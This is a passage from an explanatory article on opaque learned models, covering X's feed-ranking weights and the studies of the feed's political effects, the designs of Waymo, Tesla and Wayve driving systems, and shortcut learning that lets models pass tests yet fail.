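Suppose the model gives post A a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a reply, and gives post B a 0.04 chance of a like and a 0.03 chance of a reply. If both reactions have a weight of 1, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.07, so A goes first. If a reply has a weight of 10, the scores become

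A: 1 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.20
B: 1 × 0.04 + 10 × 0.03 = 0.34

and B goes first. The two posts tie when a reply counts exactly three times as much as a like. As with Google's hand-built signals, an engineer can say in advance what a new weight would do to the order.

The probabilities come from a neural network. An engineer can check whether they are accurate by collecting many posts to which the model gave a 3% chance of a reply and seeing whether about 3% of them got one. This would not explain why the model gave a particular post 3% for a particular user. The prediction might reflect the user's interest in the subject, a habit of arguing with the author, or a pattern that nobody has a word for.

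X's weights from August 2026 show how much can depend on these small numbers. By JOPR's reading, a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, and copying the link to a post 20. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, also gives copying a link 40 times the weight of a like. Reactions that suggest dislike have negative weights, and a report to the moderators had a weight of −234. With these weights, post A scores 0.10 and post B scores 0.17. If the model also gave B a 0.0003 chance of a report, B would lose 0.07 and fall just below A. Engineers would need tens of thousands of showings to check a prediction that small, since 10,000 should produce only three reports.

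As JOPR explains, the formula uses the chance that a particular viewer will like or report a post, not the number of likes or reports the post has already received. Some users were therefore mistaken when they divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X gives rare reactions large weights partly because their probabilities are so small that they would otherwise make no difference to the score. Reports can still affect a post in other ways, such as through moderation or as training data for the next version of the model.

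### From thousands of features to one transformer

X has released two quite different ranking systems. It released the first in March 2023, when the company was still called Twitter. That system computed about 6,000 features (measured properties that go into a model) for the candidate tweets, according to *Going Viral on Twitter by Reverse-Engineering The Algorithm*, a post on the personal blog tianpan.co. A network called the Heavy Ranker used the features to predict ten kinds of reaction, including whether the user would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes. The newsletter helloai compared the system to a city that different teams had built in layers over a decade.

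Twitter's 2023 release included the weights its ranking formula gave to predicted reactions. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* lists 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply, so a reply counted as much as 27 likes. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University called this the first time a major platform had published such a formula.

The Institute also showed that people may learn little about a number's effect by reading it in the code. Twitter's code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers by two to four. Their gain in readers could have been smaller or larger than that, because a higher score brings a tweet new reactions, which change later predictions. Only Twitter could have run the experiments needed to measure the gain. The Heavy Ranker was also a learned model, and Twitter did not release the trained version. Solomon Messing of CSMaP said the company had not released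 the model behind the most important part of the algorithm.

In the second system, which X released in January 2026, the Phoenix ranking model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. X took its design from Grok-1, a language model made by the affiliated company xAI, and adapted it to output the probabilities of reactions instead of text. X says it removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and most other hand-written rules because doing so makes its data systems much simpler. The transformer uses the sequence of posts the user has liked, replied to and shared, along with embeddings of users and posts.

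Google's search engineers made the opposite choice and kept hand-built signals so that they could find and fix faults. The data each company gets may partly explain the difference. Each time someone scrolls past a post or replies to it, X gets another example of exactly what its model is meant to predict, whereas Google has to infer from clicks whether a page was a good answer, or pay people to judge it.

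Removing the features left engineers with less to inspect. With the 2023 system, an engineer puzzled by a prediction could at least look up the inputs, which colleagues had chosen and named, and see what happened when one changed. The new model's inputs are a history of reactions and lists of numbers without assigned meanings.

X's feed still isn't an end-to-end system. People set the weights and write the filters, and by August 2026 there were also several hand-written adjustments after the sum, which JOPR describes. The software multiplies the scores of posts from strangers by 0.75. It can lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around the 15th place, so that new authors have some chance of an audience. It also marks down repeated posts by one author. The best of them keeps its full score, the next keeps 62.5%, and the two after that keep about 44% and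 34%, with a minimum of 25%. These percentages fit the formula

multiplier = 0.25 + 0.75 × (½)ᵏ

where k is the number of higher-scoring posts by the same author. An engineer can predict what any of these rules will do to a given score. The hand-written part of the feed now mostly surrounds the model, where it once also supplied the model's inputs.

### What X released and what it withheld

The January 2026 release was less complete than Elon Musk, X's owner, had promised. It contained the code for the main stages, but PPC Land found no values for the weights, no training data, no trained model and nothing about how X places advertisements. Nobody outside X could run the system. The documentation called the published model "representative" of the one X used internally, apart from changes for scale.

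Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, argued in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that the new code was less revealing than it looked. Any preference in the old system could appear as a line of code that a reader might find, but preferences in the new one come from training. If insults and outrage attract the most replies, a model trained to predict replies will learn to promote them without anyone writing an instruction to do so. The institute added that X had not described the training data and probably used a specialised model rather than the published Grok.

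The older code, from 2023, labelled tweets by Musk and by members of each party. According to comments beside them, the labels were "used purely for metrics collection" (Fortune, 2023) and were meant to ensure that changes to the system did not harm one group more than another. Wiedemann's claim that this code directly showed preferences for Musk's own posts, and measurements favouring Republicans over Democrats, is therefore weaker than his general point. Musk said he hadn't known about the labels and that they made no sense. Because the code was readable, people could at least argue about a specific line.

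In May 2026 X added a small trained version of Phoenix, along with code for placing advertisements and classifying posts. The small model has two layers and embeddings of 256 numbers, and anyone can download and run it. X ranks the live feed with a different model, so an outsider who finds an odd bias in the small one can't assume that the live feed has it too.

On 13 August X released the working weights and the code that decides whether a post may appear at all, which answered one of the main complaints about the January release. The new release also revealed that X applies two sets of visibility rules. JOPR counted 26 checks that apply only to posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, so the software can hide a post from strangers while the author's followers still see it. According to Social Media Today, X also began testing a tool that shows people any labels on their account or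 posts that might limit their visibility.

Readers of the code have to trust that it matches what runs on X's servers. In July 2026 Musk said that X would release its entire codebase after a security review and invite outside reviewers to compare it with the running system (TechNews, *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開*, 2026). That comparison would settle whether the published code is genuine. If X also published the production model, outsiders could run experiments on it, but they would understand its predictions no better than X's engineers do.

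### What the ranking favours

Researchers can study a feed without seeing its code by comparing it with another ordering of posts for the same people. Milli and colleagues did this with Twitter in February 2023, in a study published in PNAS Nexus in 2025. They recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets in their personalised timeline and hid them during the recording. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. The participants then read all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one.

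They measured differences in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much answers varied within the chronological timeline. The tweets Twitter's ranking selected expressed more anger (by 0.47 SD), more partisanship (0.24) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24). Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. After reading the selected tweets, readers felt worse about the other side, by 0.17 SD, and slightly better about their own.

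Participants also said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. They liked the tweets selected by the ranking slightly more overall (0.06 SD), but they liked the selected political tweets less than the chronological ones (by 0.18 SD). Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked timeline made people spend more time on the site, as its engineers intended.

The same people saw both sets of tweets, so angry people following angry accounts can't explain the result. The study covers only one month, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter's users in general. It also can't measure whether Twitter users learn that anger gets attention and write more angry tweets, an effect that might be larger. If they do, the chronological timeline becomes angrier too, and the difference between the two timelines understates the ranking's effect.

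The obvious remedy is to rank tweets by what people say they want. When the researchers simulated this with the same tweets, the feed contained less anger and partisanship. But most of the fall in partisanship came from showing people fewer tweets by their political opponents, and the amount of hostility towards those opponents hardly changed.

A later study traced part of the problem to one term in the formula. In September and October 2024, Ziv Epstein and colleagues collected the feeds of 715 American users of X and asked them about their values, using a standard list of 19 that includes tolerance, humility and hedonism. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to appear in the "For You" feed than posts that agreed with them, but posts from accounts users followed did reflect their values.

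People mostly liked and reposted things they agreed with, but they often replied to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). If every other interaction were a like, Twitter's 2023 weights would still give replies about two-thirds of the total (6.8 × 13.5 = 91.8, against 93.2 × 0.5 = 46.6). This is only an illustration, because the weights used in autumn 2024 are not public. X's documentation lists a single prediction for replies, so angry and friendly replies add the same amount to the score.

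The study was observational and could not prove that replies caused the mismatch, but Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, then supported its explanation. He wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", meaning posts designed to provoke, and that the company had known angry replies were bringing people more of it. He said that X had recently given the predictor "a 15x boost" for posts by friends and that this had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude, though he gave no data for the reduction. The code also suggests that "15x" was loose wording. By JOPR's account, X added 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 for original posts by people who follow each other, which made the weight four times as large.

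Suppose post A in the earlier example is by a friend and post B is by a stranger. With the ordinary August weights, A scores 0.10 and B scores 0.17, or about 0.13 after the reduction for strangers, so B still ranks first. If the reply weight for the friend's post is raised to 20, A scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 20 × 0.01 = 0.25 and overtakes B. X's engineers could make this correction without knowing why the model expected a reply to any particular post. They only had to know which prediction was causing the problem and change its weight by hand. Google's engineers kept the same kind of control over DeepRank.

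Engineers would find it harder to correct a preference that is spread across all the predictions, because the formula has no term for it that they could turn down. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) used a language model to label the values expressed in people's feeds on X, and found that ranking by engagement favoured individualistic values. When participants chose the values they wanted to see, the resulting order had no correlation with that of the original feed.

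### Whether feeds change political opinions

It is harder to show that a feed changes people than to show what it contains. The best evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign people to different feeds, so that the groups are otherwise alike.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on hostile political posts, run without X's cooperation. The experiment was published in Science in 2025, but the figures here come from the 2024 preprint. The researchers wrote a browser extension that intercepted a participant's "For You" feed and reordered it within about three seconds. A language model scored each political post on eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and support for political violence. A post with at least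 four of these features counted as hostile. Before the experiment changed the feeds, hostile posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

In the summer of 2024, during the presidential election campaign, 1,256 people completed the study, which lasted ten days for each person. Nobody's feed changed for the first three days. For the next seven, one group had hostile posts pushed far down their feeds, which cut their exposure by 91% compared with a control group. In a parallel experiment, another group saw 23% more of these posts than its own control group.

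Afterwards, participants rated how warmly they felt towards supporters of the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who had seen fewer hostile posts gave ratings 2.11 points warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more gave ratings 2.48 points colder. The researchers compare this with about three years of change in American public opinion. The estimates are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be close to zero. But the two experiments shifted ratings in opposite directions by similar amounts, which is what we would expect if the posts were the cause. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect of the extension on their experience, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

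People also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling when they saw fewer hostile posts, though this difference had disappeared by the final survey. Likes, reposts and time on the site did not change significantly, which suggests a company could demote hostile posts without losing much engagement, at least over one week. The results also complicate the idea that ranking by engagement must favour hostility. Political posts drew more reactions than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones.

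Piccardi and colleagues imposed their own ordering on people's feeds, so their experiment doesn't measure the effect of X's ranking as a whole. Gauthier and colleagues measured that directly in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned American users to either the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks; 4,965 people completed the study. Some had to switch feeds and others kept the one they already used, so the researchers could separate the effect of turning the ranking on from the effect of turning it off.

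| Outcome (percentage points) | Ranking turned on | Ranking turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes in the middle column are statistically significant, and none of those in the right-hand column are. An index combining all the questions about policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction when the ranking was turned on. About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed most or all of the time, so the effect on people who actually switched was probably somewhat larger.

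The researchers attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The ranking promoted conservative posts and demoted posts by traditional news organisations. New users of the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists, and people who left it kept following the ones they had found there. This explanation fits the data on followed accounts, but the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed had actively chosen it, and they may have been easier to influence for reasons unrelated to follows.

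In an earlier and better-known experiment, during the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. The political content that people saw changed substantially and they spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no effect on political attitudes or polarisation. Related experiments at Meta that reduced what people saw from like-minded sources found none either. These findings don't show that feed algorithms have little political effect, although many readers took them that way. The chronological-feed experiment only turned ranking off, for people who had been using it for years, and Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect when they did the same on X. Neither result rules out an effect when people first start using a ranked feed. The platforms also differ, so the effect of turning ranking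 on at X may not apply to Facebook.

The experiments conflict more directly over polarisation. Piccardi and colleagues changed people's feelings about the other party within a week, while Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on these feelings in seven weeks, whether they turned the ranking on or off. The most likely reason is that the studies changed different things. Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all of one kind of post and left the rest of the feed alone. Switching between a ranked and a chronological feed changes many things, including how many posts come from strangers, friends and news organisations, and these changes may partly cancel out. Milli and colleagues did find that tweets selected by the ranking made people feel worse about their opponents, but they asked immediately after each tweet, and the feeling may not last.

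Recommendations don't account for everything people see on YouTube. Studies reviewed by Milli and colleagues found that people often reached extreme channels through links on other sites or through their own subscriptions. Researchers and journalists had long suspected that YouTube's recommendations led viewers step by step to extremist videos.

The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues measured what X's ranking did, so it could not show whether anyone intended the conservative lean they found. The party labels in the 2023 code were for measurement, according to comments in the code, and an earlier study had found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content when it was introduced in 2016, years before Musk bought the company. Because the lean was present both before and after the change of owner, it could well be a by-product of predicting reactions, as Wiedemann suggested,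 though outsiders can't rule out deliberate choices in parts of the system that the company has kept secret.

All the experiments on X used feeds from 2023 and 2024, before the company published its transformer-based ranker. The older system, which used thousands of named features, already produced effects that its published code did not specify. Nobody has yet repeated these experiments on the new ranker.

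## Self-driving cars: how much of the driving is one learned model

Much as X did with its feed, companies that build self-driving cars are using larger learned models to replace parts that engineers designed and named, but they disagree about how far to go. Tesla and the British company Wayve describe a single network that turns camera images into driving decisions. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, uses a few large networks with some readable results between them, and a separate layer that checks their outputs.

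### One street, three designs

Suppose a car is travelling at 12 metres per second (27 miles per hour) when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. The pedestrian is 24 metres ahead and 3 metres to the right of the middle of the car's path, and is walking towards the middle at 1.5 metres per second.

A modular system handles this in stages. The detection stage turns the sensor readings into a list of objects, including a pedestrian at that position. The prediction stage uses the list to estimate that the pedestrian will reach the middle of the car's path in two seconds. The planning stage uses the prediction to choose a path and a speed, and a final stage converts these into steering and braking. Engineers can inspect results such as detection boxes, predicted trajectories and planned paths, according to the engineering blog qwagrox. If the car failed to brake, they could find out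 whether the pedestrian was missing from the list, the prediction was wrong or the plan was bad. They might not find out why, because the detector is usually a neural network itself.

In a pure end-to-end system, one network takes in the sensor readings and outputs steering and acceleration. The only intermediate results are the values of its hidden units, and none of these has to represent a particular kind of object, such as a pedestrian.

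A hybrid system has a few large learned parts. They pass each other results such as a list of objects, along with embeddings that people can't read. An engineer can check that a pedestrian is on the list, but the part that chooses the path also receives the embeddings, so the list doesn't show everything that influenced the choice.

| Design | What goes in | What comes out | What a person can inspect in between |
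|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | Sensor readings, often a detailed map | A planned path, then steering and braking | Detected objects, predicted movements, planned path |
| Hybrid | Sensor readings, often a detailed map | A planned path, which a separate layer can check | Objects and road features, but not the accompanying embeddings |
| Pure end-to-end | Sensor readings, speed, route | Steering and acceleration | Nothing, unless engineers train the network to produce extra outputs |

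The term "end-to-end" causes confusion because engineers also use it for a way of training. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo made this point in an interview quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. In end-to-end training, back-propagation uses the error in the final driving decision to adjust every part of the system, including the parts that recognise objects. A system with several parts can be trained this way, as Waymo's is.

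This kind of training makes the parts harder to interpret. A detector trained on its own learns to match labels that people wrote, such as "cyclist". When engineers also use driving errors to adjust the detector, it learns to pass on whatever information helps the later parts drive well, even if people have no word for it.

### How Waymo's cars choose a path

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and at first used many specialised models, such as one to detect pedestrians and another to recognise when a light turned green. Waymo's August 2026 blog post *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* calls this arrangement "modular spaghetti" that nobody could maintain at scale. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, which Waymo published in December 2025, describes the replacement, which has three main parts.

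The sensor fusion encoder combines readings from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. It produces embeddings and a list of objects with their attributes, fast enough for the car to react when someone appears from behind a van.

The driving vision-language model, a network trained on both images and text, interprets unusual scenes. Waymo built it with Google's Gemini and trained it further on driving data. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning on the road ahead. The lane beside it may be clear, so a system that looked only for free space might drive past, but the vision-language model can signal that the car should take another route or turn around. Waymo found such models too slow for real-time control and too poor at judging positions to drive by themselves. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026), a conference presentation, lists "rationales" in text among this model's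 outputs. Engineers can read these, but they would need other evidence that a rationale matches what led to the car's decision.

The world decoder uses the results of both to predict what other road users will do and to generate trajectories for the car, which are paths with a speed at each point.

In older systems, a programmer decided what to record about each object, such as a vehicle's type, its speed and whether its turn signal was on. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told Understanding AI that driving involves "a lot of richness that is very hard to engineer". The publication suspects that Waymo now represents each object by an embedding, which is a list of numbers, as in its 2024 research paper. For a pedestrian, some of the numbers might encode the position of the head, arms and legs.

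The full models are too large to run in a car, so Waymo first trains large "teacher" models and then trains smaller "student" models to imitate them, a method called distillation. If a teacher gives a 70% probability to slowing down in some scene and 30% to changing lanes, a student trained to match both figures gets more information than it would from a record of what one driver did. Waymo gives the students the same arrangement of parts as the teachers, so the car still produces a list of objects. But a student is a different network, so what engineers discover about a teacher's inner workings may not be true of the student.

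The same underlying model is also the basis for the simulator in which Waymo trains and tests its driving software, and for a "Critic" that searches driving records for mistakes. Waymo says that without a good Critic, the driving model risks "grading its own homework". The Critic and the driving model could still share blind spots, because both come from the same underlying model. Waymo also has human experts judge whether a new version is ready.

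### A trajectory proposed, checked and rejected

A separate validation layer checks each trajectory against limits set by physics and traffic law before the car follows it. Waymo calls this layer "a hard backstop". The company hasn't published the limits, so the ones in the following example are invented.

Suppose the world decoder responds to the pedestrian with a trajectory that continues at 12 metres per second. The car would cover the 24 metres in 2 seconds. In that time the pedestrian would walk 1.5 × 2 = 3 metres and be in the middle of the car's path when it arrived, so the validation layer rejects the trajectory.

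The decoder's next proposal is to continue for one second and then brake at 4 metres per second squared. The distance a car needs to stop is

d = v² / 2a

where v is its speed and a is its rate of braking. Here that comes to 144 / 8 = 18 metres. The car would already have travelled 12 metres before braking, which makes 30 in total, 6 more than it has. The layer rejects this trajectory too. If the decoder then proposes to brake immediately at the same rate, the car stops after 18 metres, 6 metres short of the pedestrian's line. Tyres on a dry road can manage roughly twice that braking, so the trajectory passes.

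An engineer replaying the scene could follow all of this arithmetic without knowing why the decoder first proposed to drive on. The arithmetic also relies on numbers from learned models. If the decoder had predicted that the pedestrian would stand still, the first trajectory would have passed the same check, with the pedestrian 3 metres from the middle of the car's path. If the encoder had missed the pedestrian, the check would have had no pedestrian to test the trajectory against. Waymo calls the layer independent, but it also says in its December post that the world decoder supplies signals for validating trajectories, so the check may share some of the errors it is meant to catch.

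Waymo calls the checking layer itself "AI-based". It draws on reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty) and on reasoning inspired by generative AI. Engineers can read a fixed limit on braking, but a learned judgment that a path is too risky may be as hard to explain as the decision to propose that path. Waymo hasn't said how much of the checking uses fixed rules and how much is learned. Its engineers presumably know, so this part of the uncertainty comes from secrecy.

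### Why Tesla gave up separate stages

Tesla sells driver-assistance software called Full Self-Driving (FSD). Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI team, explained the design in an October 2025 conference talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*. Tesla had used a modular design because it was "so much easier to debug", but switched to a single network. The network takes in video from seven or eight cameras, plus the route and the car's speed and motion, and produces the next steering and acceleration commands.

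His main reason was that "codifying human values is really difficult". For example, a car approaching an obstacle can brake early and gently or late and hard. People's preferences depend on the speed and the situation, and Tesla's engineers could not write them down well.

Elluswamy gives the example of a large puddle on a two-way road. In a modular system, engineers typically assign a penalty to each undesirable thing, and the planner picks the path with the lowest total. Suppose driving through a puddle has a penalty of 5 and entering the oncoming lane has a penalty of 100. The car will always drive through the puddle, even when the oncoming lane is visibly empty for a long way. Engineers could reduce the penalty for entering the oncoming lane when no car is visible, but that would be dangerous just before a bend. The penalty must therefore also depend on how far the car can see, and engineers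 must keep adding conditions for new circumstances. Tesla's network instead learns the trade-off from examples of driving.

He also showed a car waiting for the last of some chickens to cross a road, and another reversing to go around geese that were standing still. In a second talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), he joked that a modular system would need "a chicken leg detector" to tell the difference. Tesla chose these clips, so they illustrate his argument but don't show how often the network gets such cases right.

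In a post quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Elluswamy argued that a network trained on human driving will also learn human values. But people drive differently, and some drive badly, so the values depend on which examples Tesla selects. They are also hard to inspect or correct. If an engineer thought a modular car entered the oncoming lane too readily, she could raise the penalty for doing so from 100 to 150, but with a single network she would have to change the training and test the result.

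Elluswamy's second reason was that the connections between stages lose information. Suppose a detector gives a 90% chance that an object on the road is an empty cardboard box and a 10% chance that it is a concrete block. Hitting the box has a cost of 1, hitting the block 1,000, and braking hard 20. If the detector passes on only its best guess, "box", the planner compares 1 with 20 and drives on. If it passes on both probabilities, the expected cost of driving on is

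0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 100.9

and the planner brakes. Engineers can pass on probabilities, but the possibilities multiply. Twenty objects with two possible identities each give 2²⁰, or about a million, versions of the scene. In a single network, the uncertainty can influence the decision without anyone having to list the versions.

A single network also takes a predictable amount of time to reach a decision, which matters when a car has to react quickly.

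### What extra outputs can show

Elluswamy warned of the main danger of this design, which is that the network may learn "all kinds of spurious correlations". He estimated that 30 seconds of video and other data amount to about two billion tokens (small units of input), which the network must reduce to two, one for steering and one for acceleration. Pomerleau's ALVINN found a misleading shortcut in the roadside grass with only 960 inputs, and a network with two billion can find many more. To counter this, Tesla trains on rare events. Its customers' cars could supply 500 years of driving a day, most of it uneventful, and software picks out the unusual moments.

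Tesla also trains the network to produce outputs that people can inspect. The network can reconstruct the scene in three dimensions, mark objects, traffic lights and road boundaries, or explain a decision in words. If a car slowed down on a road that looked empty, an engineer could check whether the reconstruction contained an obstacle. Full explanations take too long to generate for every decision, so the car can drive without them.

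Tesla's network produces these outputs alongside the driving decision, whereas a modular planner receives information about a pedestrian only if the detector lists one. Elluswamy said that "the only thing that actually matters in the car is the control actions". The network could reconstruct a pedestrian in the right place and still fail to brake, or omit the pedestrian and brake anyway. The outputs are evidence of what information the network has, but not of what it used to make the driving decision. Elluswamy suggested that they also give some guarantees about safety, but the outputs alone cannot support that claim.

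Waymo's list of objects falls between the two. The world decoder receives both the list and the embeddings, so it could respond to something that isn't listed. The list is still useful because the validation layer can check a trajectory against the position of each listed object before the car moves.

### Wayve and Huawei

Wayve has trained one foundation model, a large network meant to serve many uses, to handle all of the driving. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, contrasts this with what he calls the classical robotics approach, in which engineers break the problem into components and "largely hand-engineer them". Wayve argues that a single network adapts more easily to new cities and driving conditions.

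Wayve's diagram, however, includes a "safety expert sub-system". Understanding AI could not determine exactly what it does. In 2024 Wayve wrote about giving its models an "innate safety reflex" and said this part of the system could use additional sensors. That sounds somewhat like Waymo's fast encoder, though the resemblance may be superficial.

In China, Huawei supplies driver-assistance software to several carmakers. ADS 3, the version introduced in 2024, used one large network to perceive the scene, a second to predict, decide and plan, and a separate safety network. Huawei called the design end-to-end, but by the definitions used for Waymo and Tesla it was closer to a hybrid.

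### The case for and against readable stages

Waymo warned in an August post that pure end-to-end systems "run the risk of black box failures" because it is hard to understand how they make decisions. Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice-president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that Waymo had tried such systems and that they could not meet its safety standard at its scale of operation.

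Waymo has published some support for this. In 2024 its researchers described EMMA, an experimental model built on Gemini that turned camera images directly into planned trajectories. EMMA handled complicated scenes well but was poor at spatial reasoning and needed a lot of computing power. Dolgov called this kind of design "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale. But EMMA is one prototype, and its weaknesses might not apply to a network Tesla designed to run in a car.

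A better argument for separate parts is that engineers can test them separately. If they know which objects are in a recorded scene, they can check whether the encoder found them all, without waiting for a missed object to cause bad driving. An error in an end-to-end system may not affect steering in a thousand tests and then cause a crash in the next. Engineers can run some of the same tests on extra outputs such as Tesla's, but a pass is less informative when the driving decision doesn't depend on the output.

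Tesla and Wayve reply that simple designs tend to perform best as companies add data and computing power, a pattern that AI researchers call the "bitter lesson". On this view, hand-made stages help at first but later limit the system. Waymo partly agrees, since it has also moved to fewer, larger models and lets data determine what they pass to one another.

Each side's objection applies best to designs that the other no longer uses. Elluswamy's objection to lost information is strong against a planner that receives only labels, but Waymo's embeddings carry much of what the labels leave out. Waymo's objection to black boxes is strongest against a network that produces only steering commands, but Tesla's can produce much more and Wayve's has some kind of safety subsystem. Understanding AI concluded that Waymo's design would be very similar to its competitors' if Waymo removed the sensor fusion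 encoder. The companies still disagree about whether a car needs a separate part for speed and precise positions, and whether something outside the main network should be able to block its decisions.

Each company also has a commercial reason to exaggerate the difference. Axios pointed out that the safety standards Waymo recommends would favour a company that has already done years of testing. Wayve raised $1 billion in 2024 while presenting itself as a radical alternative, and optimism about self-driving has lifted Tesla's share price.

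### How many cars, and who watches the road

With driver assistance (Level 2), a person must supervise the car at all times. With full automation (Level 4), the car needs no driver within its permitted area. Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4. The company had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) reports that it was operating in 15 US metropolitan areas. State data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) show that its cars completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone in September, or about 357,000 a week, and that nearly half the miles Waymo drives there carry no passenger.

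Almost all Teslas that use FSD still need a supervising driver. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* states that FSD (Supervised) requires "active driver supervision" and "does not make the vehicle autonomous". Tesla counted 1.74 million active subscriptions at the end of September 2026, more than 400 for every Waymo vehicle. That total includes people who paid for the software outright, as Lambert (2026) noted in *Tesla FSD 'subscriptions' hit 1.74M, counted the way Musk's pay package wants*. It also doesn't measure how often people use the software.

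Tesla's robotaxi service is much smaller than Waymo's. In July 2026 Tesla listed Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa as cities where it was expanding unsupervised rides, while its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area had safety drivers. By the end of September its robotaxis had driven about 2 million miles (nearly 3.2 million kilometres) unsupervised, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026). Waymo had passed 200 million miles by August. Tesla's fleet may also be smaller than the list of cities suggests. *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles* (Lambert, 2026) reported eight active vehicles in Austin over one week in September.

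In December 2025, Wayve was still preparing to bring its technology to market, according to Understanding AI. Tesla offers supervised FSD in nine EU countries but was still seeking approval in China in October 2026.

Waymo's lead in driverless miles doesn't prove that its architecture is better. The company started earlier, and its cars use lidar, radar and detailed maps, which Tesla's don't. Any of these could explain the gap. Tesla's unsupervised miles show that an end-to-end network can drive without a person at the wheel, but they don't show how safely it would drive across a fleet the size of Waymo's.

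In a supervised Tesla, the driver does part of the job of Waymo's validation layer. A driver who brakes when the car heads for a pedestrian doesn't need to know why the network produced that path. Tesla's executives expect to let some customers use FSD without supervision from around the middle of 2027, according to *特斯拉利润暴跌4成！马斯克也坐不住了，连放七大招* (郭, 2026). Those cars will have to catch such errors without a driver's help.

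## Why a model that passes its tests can still fail

Engineers test a new model before their company lets it rank search results or control a driverless car. They usually divide their examples at random, train the model on one part and test it on the rest. A high score is good evidence only of how the model will perform on more examples of the same kind, and even there an average can hide a small group of cases in which the model nearly always fails.

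A model's opacity is a safety risk as well as an inconvenience. Engineers can't read an opaque model to work out what it would do in a case nobody tested, so a fault that the tests miss is likely to stay in the product until it causes a failure.

### Shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails in harder conditions. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures arranged the same way, but did no better than guessing when position no longer matched shape. At least three rules fitted the training pictures: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A test on similar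 pictures therefore couldn't have shown which rule the network had learned. Pomerleau's van had also learned a shortcut, steering by the roadside grass.

Suppose that in a set of photographs, 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels stand on sand. A model that tells the two animals apart using only the background scores 95% on test photographs from the same set. On photographs where 95% of the cows stand on sand and 95% of the camels stand on grass, it scores 5%.

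Networks often learn a mixture of the intended feature and a shortcut. Waterbirds is a standard test set in which most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023), a network with ordinary training scored 97.3% on average but only 63.2% on its worst group, water birds on land. A rule based on the background alone would have got nearly all of that group wrong, so the network had evidently learned something about the birds too.

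*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a network trained on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health. Its AUC is the probability that it gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without, so guessing gives 0.5. The network reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

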